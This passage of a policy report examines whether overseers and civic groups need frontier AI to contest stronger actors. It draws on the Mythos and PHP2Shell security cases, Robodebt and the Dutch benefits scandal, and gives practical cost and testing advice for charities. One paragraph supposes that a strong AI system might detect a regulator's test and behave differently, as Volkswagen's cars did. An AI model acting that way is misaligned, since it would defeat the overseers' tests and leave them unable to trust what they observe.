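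*Agentic Inequality* focuses more on who has better agents and who has more of them. A company with thousands of agents can try many approaches at once, and the paper warns that "networks of agents that operate at machine speed" may decide contests that used to depend on people's choices. But it accepts that a cheaper "good-enough tier" may suffice for most basic uses. It also cites research in which several limited agents outperformed one advanced agent, provided they differed enough from each other.

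*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* cites bargaining experiments like Anthropic's as early evidence of "predictable losses for the ill-equipped agent". It leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes agents that defend users against online platforms, for example by browsing on their behalf so that the platform can't track them. A small model could probably do much of this if the platform gave it access, so the proposal depends at least as much on access as on capability.

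### A head start for defenders

The best evidence for parity comes from software security, where attackers and defenders search the same programs for the same mistakes. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone because of its hacking ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited it to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could start using it before attackers had a similar model.

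Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equally good at first, partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, but the difference became clear on newer, harder ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports an advance over earlier frontier models, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

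The evidence that finding flaws requires a frontier model is weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The security company AISLE says even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

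Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This saves experts' time, which defenders often lack. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also suggests that success may depend on how well people direct such models and check their findings.

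*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that by late May some security experts thought the broader response had been overblown. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting access pointless. If open models trail by six or seven months in this field, restricting access gives defenders that long to prepare, but no lasting protection.

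### Ten weeks to fix PHP

Events in October showed how much a few months can matter. PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed signs of a serious weakness in 2024, but nobody could show how an attacker would use it. Every possible fix had drawbacks, the security team couldn't agree on one, and the work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls this a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources. The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) reports that the foundation had one full-time staff member and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

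On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that the weakness could let an attacker take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes a BBC correspondent who credits frontier models with turning the old worry into a working attack. The fix then became the foundation's top priority and came out on 21 October, 71 days after the Calif researcher's finding.

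Keeping the flaws secret for that long was difficult. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that rumours spread on social media about two days before the release. Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and another company published the fix early, which allowed attackers to study it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

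Attackers may have started even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. The foundation said it had no evidence that anyone had succeeded before the flaws became public, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, cites Amazon's finding of some exploitation by then. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), a suspected China-linked group used AI to help take over 25 servers and enter a network affiliated with the US government.

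Mass hacking didn't follow in the first days. Whittaker credits the private warnings that large web hosts received before the release, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted.

If the defenders' best model had been seven months behind, they might not have had their working demonstration until March 2027, about five months after the first attempted attacks. This delay supports the parity view if the attackers found the flaws themselves. But if they stole the details from the defenders, as Whittaker thinks possible, they would have had nothing to steal until the defenders found the flaws.

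A better model also couldn't remove the other causes of delay. The developers had known of the weakness for about two years and could have fixed it without knowing how to exploit it. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the November fixes for seven more critical flaws include a repair to October's incomplete fix.

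A charity with a PHP website needs somebody to install these updates, but that person doesn't need a frontier model. The people who write the updates seem to need one, or at least help from somebody who has one. The PHP Foundation got its help from outside companies, and millions of websites could then benefit.

### Finding one mistake or all of them

Defending software is unusually demanding because a single missed flaw can be enough for an attacker. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws. The defender's tool finds and fixes 90% of them, and the attacker's tool has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw with probability

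1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)^20 = 64%.

If the defender's tool fixed 99%, the attacker's chance would fall to about 10%, so a seemingly small improvement in the tool makes a large difference.

A citizen who contests a decision is usually in the attacker's position, because one serious mistake by the agency may be enough to overturn it. If a decision contains five such mistakes and a modest tool has an independent 40% chance of spotting each, it finds at least one 92% of the time. A tool twice as good would raise this to more than 99%. The agency would gain much more from the same improvement, because it has to catch all five.

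The better tool matters more when there is only one mistake, because it then has an 80% chance of finding it, compared with 40% for the weaker tool. The parity argument is therefore strongest for institutions that make few mistakes and hide them well.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a simple mistake hundreds of thousands of times. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the method failed for anyone whose income varied.

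Take a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other half. Averaging assumes that she earned A$750 in every fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to

500 − 0.5 × (750 − 100) = A$175.

The software therefore calculates that she received A$325 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$4,225. She owes nothing, and she can prove it with her payslips and a pocket calculator.

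Finding the payslips was harder. The scheme expected recipients to supply old pay records, and LSJ reports that the cases it was originally meant to cover dated from 2010 to 2013. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. A reminder and a template letter to a former employer might have helped them, but a model that reasons better about benefits law would have made little difference.

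Officials also had early warnings. The minister Bill Shorten later said the first legal advice was that the scheme didn't comply with the law. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The department didn't appeal against his decisions, but it kept averaging. The Canberra Times quotes the later royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning".

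By not appealing, the government kept rulings against Robodebt out of public view, because the tribunal's first level met in private and an appeal to the second level would have made the rulings public. University of Sydney (2023) counts 220 rulings against the scheme that the government never appealed. The speech in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* puts the number of ignored cases at at least 424. Even the best model could not have helped a tenant or claimant find a precedent among these decisions, because they weren't published.

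Carney, a university professor, said that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. A modest tool could have done the most good by helping more people appeal. If one in 20 of the people who paid debts they didn't owe had appealed, the tribunal would have received about 19,000 cases, and the government would have found it much harder to keep the rulings quiet.

It took two lawsuits to force the government to change the scheme. When a nurse named Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the agency cancelled her debt, which left the court with little reason to rule on the scheme. Legal aid lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal basis and announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

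A class action was settled for A$1.2 billion in 2020. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. People could find the error by hand, so relying on a tool nine months behind the frontier wouldn't have delayed its discovery. A frontier model also couldn't have made the department accept that it had made the error.

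The public learned most of this from a royal commission, an inquiry with the power to demand evidence. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" and says the government produced more than 958,000 documents. A small model could now sort through them cheaply, but no charity could have obtained them. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the commission's sealed chapter, which recommended investigations of people involved, came out only in April 2026.

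### The Dutch benefits scandal

The error in Robodebt was easy to see once somebody knew the formula. In the Netherlands, parents often couldn't tell why the tax authority had chosen to investigate them. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments, often over small mistakes in their paperwork. One of its tools was a model that gave applications a risk score. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used Dutch citizenship as an indicator. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

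An overseer could have detected this bias without understanding the model. The case seems to support the fourth step of the parity argument because a parent couldn't follow how the system had reached its score, but an overseer only needed to compare investigation rates. If the authority had investigated 300 of 10,000 Dutch applicants and 300 of 2,000 foreign applicants, the rates would have been 3% and 15%, and a spreadsheet would have been enough to show that foreign applicants were five times as likely to be investigated. The authority would then have had to explain the difference, and it might have had a lawful explanation for part of it.

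The overseer needs the authority's records to make this comparison, but parents had trouble getting even their own files, which officials had partly blacked out. Dutch courts also upheld the harsh repayment rules for years. Better arguments might have changed the judges' minds sooner, so a stronger model could have helped here more than in Australia. But lawyers were already making such arguments, which suggests the difference would have been small.

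### How the four steps hold up

The first step, that stronger systems search more options, fits PHP well. Finding a working attack took a kind of search that earlier researchers hadn't managed. In Robodebt there was nothing to search for, because one wrong formula explained most of the unlawful debts. If an agency instead used a frontier model to look for a lawful-looking reason to refuse each claimant individually, each reason might need its own investigation, and a weak tool could miss many of them.

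An agency can adapt to challenges without AI. The Australian government kept the same formula for years and responded to challenges by leaving unfavourable rulings unpublished and cancelling the debts of people who sued. An AI system could recommend the same tactics, perhaps by predicting which claimants will go to court. Requiring an agency to publish rulings against it and apply them to everyone in the same position would prevent these tactics, but giving claimants a stronger model wouldn't.

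Speed matters most when the damage can't be undone. After a break-in, nobody can make stolen data secret again. A wrongful debt can also do permanent harm, and Robodebt has been linked to several suicides. But a court can suspend a demand and order repayment. Sending 10,000 letters in a second would be less dangerous if the agency had to wait for an answer before collecting. A cheap tool could then help every recipient reply in time.

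In both benefits cases, secrecy was the larger obstacle to outsiders following the decisions. The Australian Government has accepted that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court did. In March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to require transparency, safeguards and oversight for automated decisions. Such a law would give overseers with modest tools more information to work with.

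Both scandals, though, involved fairly crude systems and errors that eventually came to light. They can't show how overseers would fare against an agency that used a frontier model to make its decisions look reasonable, because errors hidden that way might never become a scandal.

### Contests that may still require parity

An auditor with complete records and a few years to investigate may be able to contest an AI-run company's complex tax planning with a weaker model than the company's. If a company has 20 yes-or-no choices about how to arrange its subsidiaries and contracts, it can arrange them in more than a million ways, and a strong model could search for the one that minimizes its tax. The auditor's job is easier in one respect, because the auditor only has to examine the arrangement the company used.

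The legislators who write the tax rule have a harder job, because they have to anticipate every arrangement that might exploit it, much as PHP's developers have to find every serious flaw. A tax authority that can afford only a few weeks of a frontier model might therefore do best to use it to look for loopholes in its own draft rules before they take effect. The same applies to a regulator that drafts a standard contract or a city that designs a grant scheme.

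Pricing is difficult for a different reason. *Agentic Inequality* cites work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) on pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above competitive levels without explicit agreement. If two landlords' programs each learn that the other will match a rent cut, both may keep rents high. A tenants' group sees only the high rents, which could also result from rising costs or a shortage of flats.

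A regulator could test for this by running copies of both programs, lowering one landlord's rent and watching how the other program responds. The test requires access to the software more than a highly capable model. But a strong system might behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. The regulator might then need a comparable model to design tests that look like ordinary business.

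Direct evidence on these contests is scarce. The bargaining experiments measure what a weaker agent loses on price, and the security tests measure how well models attack software, but neither measures whether an overseer can find a hidden strategy in a company's accounts. Researchers could test this by having a frontier model conceal an unlawful scheme in an invented company's books, then asking models of different ages to find it. They would also need to vary how many of the records the overseer receives. If an older model with all the records did better than a frontier model with half of them, a regulator would have good reason to spend money on lawyers who can demand documents.

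Until such tests exist, parity looks most necessary when a strong opponent can do irreversible harm within hours or days, or when an overseer has to close every loophole in advance. Few citizens face either situation alone. A security team, tax authority or competition regulator can use a frontier model on behalf of millions of people, if it has the staff to act on what the model finds.

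## Should a civic group rent a frontier model or run its own?

A tenants' charity, unlike a tax authority, rarely has to close every loophole in advance, so it can choose its model mostly on practical grounds. It could send its questions to a hosted frontier model and pay for each use, run a large open-weight model on rented machines, or run a small model on a computer in its own office.

### Ability for the task

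The largest open-weight models come close to hosted frontier models on some benchmarks. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Kimi came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions. This fits Interconnects' view that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially when users keep bringing new problems. That robustness probably matters more for an advice line, which gets new problems all day, than for a tool that reads the same form a thousand times.

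Small models can do well on narrower work. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested them on ordinary newsroom hardware by having them search environmental, legal and business documents. They could cite their sources accurately, but their reliability varied enough that a journalist still had to check the results.

### Costs at low and high volume

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's small model at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, the same prices OpenAI listed for its GPT-6 Luna.

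Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, which fits in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent for one B300 at $10.85 an hour, so the server would cost about $87 an hour. The real price may be lower. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions.

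A small model needs much less. The 17-gigabyte version of Qwen 3.8 27B fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A group that doesn't want to buy a card can rent a larger one for $0.97 to $2.19 an hour, according to the October prices in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026).

The table assumes that each case takes 8,000 input tokens for letters, rules and instructions, and 2,000 output tokens for reasoning and the answer. It assumes that the group rents the large server for 160 hours a month. It also assumes that an office computer costs $4,000, lasts three years, handles one case a minute and draws 400 watts, with electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour.

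| Arrangement | 500 cases a month | 100,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, hosted | $72 | $14,400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, hosted | $0.90 | $180 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server | $13,900 | $13,900 |
| Small model on office computers | $112 | $467 |

At the higher volume, the group needs three office computers, and the large server must handle 625 cases an hour. A group with only 500 cases could rent the server for one four-hour session a month, but that would still cost about $350, nearly five times as much as Fable 5.2. mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025) describes a more efficient way to run popular open models, through a hosting company that shares its machines among many customers and charges by the token.

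Running a small model in the office doesn't save money in this example, because a hosted small model is cheaper at both volumes. Privacy and stability are better reasons to run one locally. The figures also leave out staff costs. A technician paid $40 an hour for one day a month costs $320, more than four times the bill for 500 cases with Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for work that can wait and a 10% surcharge for keeping all processing in the United States. Because prices for a given level of ability keep falling, a group should avoid multi-year commitments. The Open Data Institute gives governments the same advice.

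### Staff needed

A group that uses a hosted model needs somebody to write the instructions, maintain the sources and test the answers. Running its own model adds technical work. Attention Markets' *Private, Free, and Powerful*, a guide based on newsroom tasks, estimates that setting up basic chat with a small model takes five minutes and adding document search takes 20.

mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for contacting politicians and requesting official information, tried a 7-billion-parameter model called OLMo-2 on a laptop. Getting the software to use the laptop's graphics card was fiddly. The model produced useful results, though it was slower and needed more detailed instructions than OpenAI's models. Setting up a dependable service takes longer than a trial like this.

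A small service can also depend too much on one person. Fight Health Insurance uses its creator's own graphics cards to answer patients, and ZenML questions how long a project with so few resources can last. A large open-weight model needs even more technical help, because somebody has to keep a server with eight linked chips running and secure.

### Privacy of claimants' files

A benefits file may contain medical letters, bank statements and the names of children. mySociety used the laptop because people sometimes put personal details in its survey responses, even though the form asks them not to. Civio, an investigative non-profit in Madrid, is building a local agent to manage its donor records for the same reason. About half of its revenue comes from more than 2,300 small donors (de Vega, *Civio is building an AI agent for donor management*), so a leak could threaten its survival.

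Hosted models can offer some protection too. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* describes how the British government runs an Anthropic model inside its own Amazon cloud account and excludes the types of document likely to contain personal data from the tool's searches. A charity could also remove names and addresses from a file before sending it. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* covers a 1.5-billion-parameter model that does this on a laptop. The model works less well on non-English text, and OpenAI recommends that a person check sensitive files.

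Removing names doesn't always make a person anonymous. A letter about a school caretaker with a rare disease in a small village may still identify him. Keeping the file in the office avoids sending it to a provider, but then the charity itself has to protect it from theft and hacking. Claimants' files may be less safe on an unencrypted laptop than with a well-run hosted service.

### When a provider retires a model

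Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and *AI API Pricing June 2026* (2026) gives its retirement date as 15 June 2026. Anthropic now lists it as retired except on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A charity that rented it directly from Anthropic therefore had about 13 months before it had to switch to another model or provider.

Suppose this charity had tested its benefits tool on 200 old cases, and Sonnet 4 got 190 right. The replacement gets 194 right, but four of its six mistakes are on cases that Sonnet 4 got right, and all four involve self-employed claimants. The advisers carefully check the kinds of answers the old tool tended to get wrong, but they have learned to trust it on self-employment. Unless somebody reruns the tests and reads the failures, the new model could harm self-employed claimants even though it is more accurate overall.

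Access to a rented model can also end suddenly. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that government directives had forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models. Groups can lose custom models too. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and existing customers can use their fine-tuned models only until the company retires the base models.

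Some product names stay the same when the provider changes the model behind them. OpenAI uses two names ending in "latest" for its cybersecurity models, and will point them to newer models as these come out. A civic tool should use the name of a fixed version wherever the provider offers one, so that its model doesn't change suddenly.

Nobody can withdraw weights that a group has already downloaded. mySociety uses a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama to flag immigration correspondence on its information-request website, and can keep using that version for as long as it works. If the software and settings also stay the same, old test results remain valid for the same kind of case.

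The model's knowledge of the law still goes out of date, but this matters less if the tool looks up current rules in a separate collection. The model also falls further behind new ones, which matters most when an opponent keeps upgrading.

Some groups will also want to consider a provider's usage rules, its influence over how the model answers, and the country an open model comes from.

### An advice charity, a newsroom and a Swiss canton

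Citizens Advice in Greater Manchester chose a hosted model for Caddy, a tool that drafts answers for its advisers. Stanford Law School reports that clients waited longer because rising living costs had increased demand and the charity was short of experienced supervisors. Caddy uses only trusted sources, and a supervisor reviews every draft before an adviser sees it (SCVO, *Building Caddy*, 2025).

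In a randomised trial, 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough for supervisors to pass on unchanged. That saves time, but the rest needed correction or replacement, so the charity couldn't safely drop the review. The model is a setting in the published code, *caddy chatbot*, so the charity can switch to another model on Amazon's service without rewriting the tool, though it would still have to test the change.

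The Basel news outlet Bajour runs the Apertus model on local machines. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus as a public alternative to commercial models, and publish its weights, training data and code. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Bajour uses the model to prepare political news for a daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Journalists can use it to trace what a politician has said over time and look for contradictions, which would otherwise take days.

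Bajour's editor values knowing how the developers built the model. This account comes from those developers and gives no error rates. Still, the task suits an older model, because the transcripts don't change in response to the search and a journalist can check a quotation against the original before publishing it.

The Canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents without sending them to a commercial provider. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) lists Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian among the languages the canton's staff need. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages.

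In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the AI company Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translations involving Switzerland's national languages. Yet an Artificialy manager estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This suggests that a model can lag well behind the best and still be acceptable for translation.

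Apertus did less well at answering citizens' questions. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in a search tool for city information. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than the first version and more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information. But it was still worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer faithful to the sources, and Liip hasn't used it for clients. It got Zurich's population wrong in one answer, partly because the search hadn't selected the latest figures.

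A publicly built model gives public bodies more control, but somebody has to keep paying for it. Apertus, one such model, uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, and its developers train it only on data they can publish. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would take about 70 gigabytes and fit on a single 96-gigabyte card. The developers offer 16 compact versions for weaker hardware.

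### Passing hard cases to a stronger model

A group can use a small model for routine cases and have it pass hard ones to a frontier model. Software developers call this routing. It works only if the small model, or another part of the tool, can identify the hard cases.

Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are hard. The small model gets 2% of routine cases and 40% of hard ones wrong, while the frontier model gets 1% and 10% wrong. If the tool recognises a share *r* of the hard cases and passes on only those, the expected number of errors is

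800 × 0.02 + 200 × (0.1*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*)) = 96 − 60*r*.

The table uses the prices of Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and the same number of tokens per case as before.

| Hard cases recognised | Cases passed on | Errors per 1,000 cases | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (small model alone) | 0 | 96 | $1.80 |
| 50% | 100 | 66 | $16.20 |
| 90% | 180 | 42 | $27.72 |
| 100% | 200 | 36 | $30.60 |
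| Frontier model for everything | 1,000 | 28 | $144.00 |

These figures may make the mixed design look better than it is, because they assume that the small model is equally likely to be wrong on the hard cases it flags and the ones it misses. A model that misreads a rule may also fail to flag the case as hard. If the small model is wrong on 60% of the hard cases it misses and would have been wrong on only 20% of those it flags, then flagging half of them leaves 86 errors instead of 66, only slightly fewer than the small model would make alone.

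Telling a model to identify difficult questions and pass them on is risky, because the models tested on UK government questions almost never declined to answer. Fixed rules are safer for features a program can detect, such as a missing document, income from abroad or a court date within a week. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a model that sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. A charity could add its own types, but it would have to measure how many hard cases the sorting misses.

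Routing may not be worth the trouble for a small charity. With 500 cases a month, a router that recognised 90% of the hard ones would save about $58 compared with using Fable 5.2 for everything. With 100,000 cases, the router would save about $11,600 but cause 1,400 more errors, so using the frontier model for everything would cost roughly $8 extra for each error avoided. That is worth paying if an error could cost somebody a month's benefit, but perhaps too expensive if it only puts a consultation comment in the wrong group.

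A mixed design that sends hard cases to a hosted model also weakens privacy, because those cases often contain the most personal details. A charity that runs a small model in its office to protect claimants' privacy may do better to pass hard cases to an adviser instead.

### Choosing and testing a model

A group should start by writing test cases from its own closed files, with the permission of the people involved and without their names. It should include difficult and badly written cases, and a few that lack an important fact. An adviser then records the right answer to each case, and before testing, the group decides which errors it can't accept. GOV.UK Chat's developers, for example, score factual accuracy separately from completeness because a correct answer may still leave out a deadline.

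About 150 cases are enough for a useful test. By the auditor's formula, if a tool makes no serious errors on 150 randomly chosen cases, the group can be 95% confident that the tool's rate of serious errors is below about 2%. If one serious error in 50 is too many, the group needs to test more cases or have an adviser check the tool's answers.

The group can then test a small model and move to larger ones until one passes. It should read the failures before each move, because a larger model won't help if the search found an outdated rule. It should also save some cases for a final test, since it may otherwise adjust the instructions until they work only on the cases it has already used. If no model passes, the tool can still draft answers for advisers to correct.

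Next, the group should ask whether anybody will respond to the tool's output. A tool that explains eligibility rules needs new tests when the rules or the model change. A tool for replying to an insurer also needs to be tested every few months against a current frontier model, using cases from the insurer's latest refusals. If the frontier model does noticeably better, the group can rent it for the replies and keep the smaller model for the forms.

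Finally, the group needs a fallback that has passed the same tests. If it rents a hosted model, the fallback could be another company's model or a small downloaded one. If it runs its own, a hosted model could take over when its computer breaks, as long as claimants' files are allowed to leave the office. Switching to the fallback for one day a year would show whether it still works, and advisers should keep a paper list of urgent deadlines in case neither model is available.
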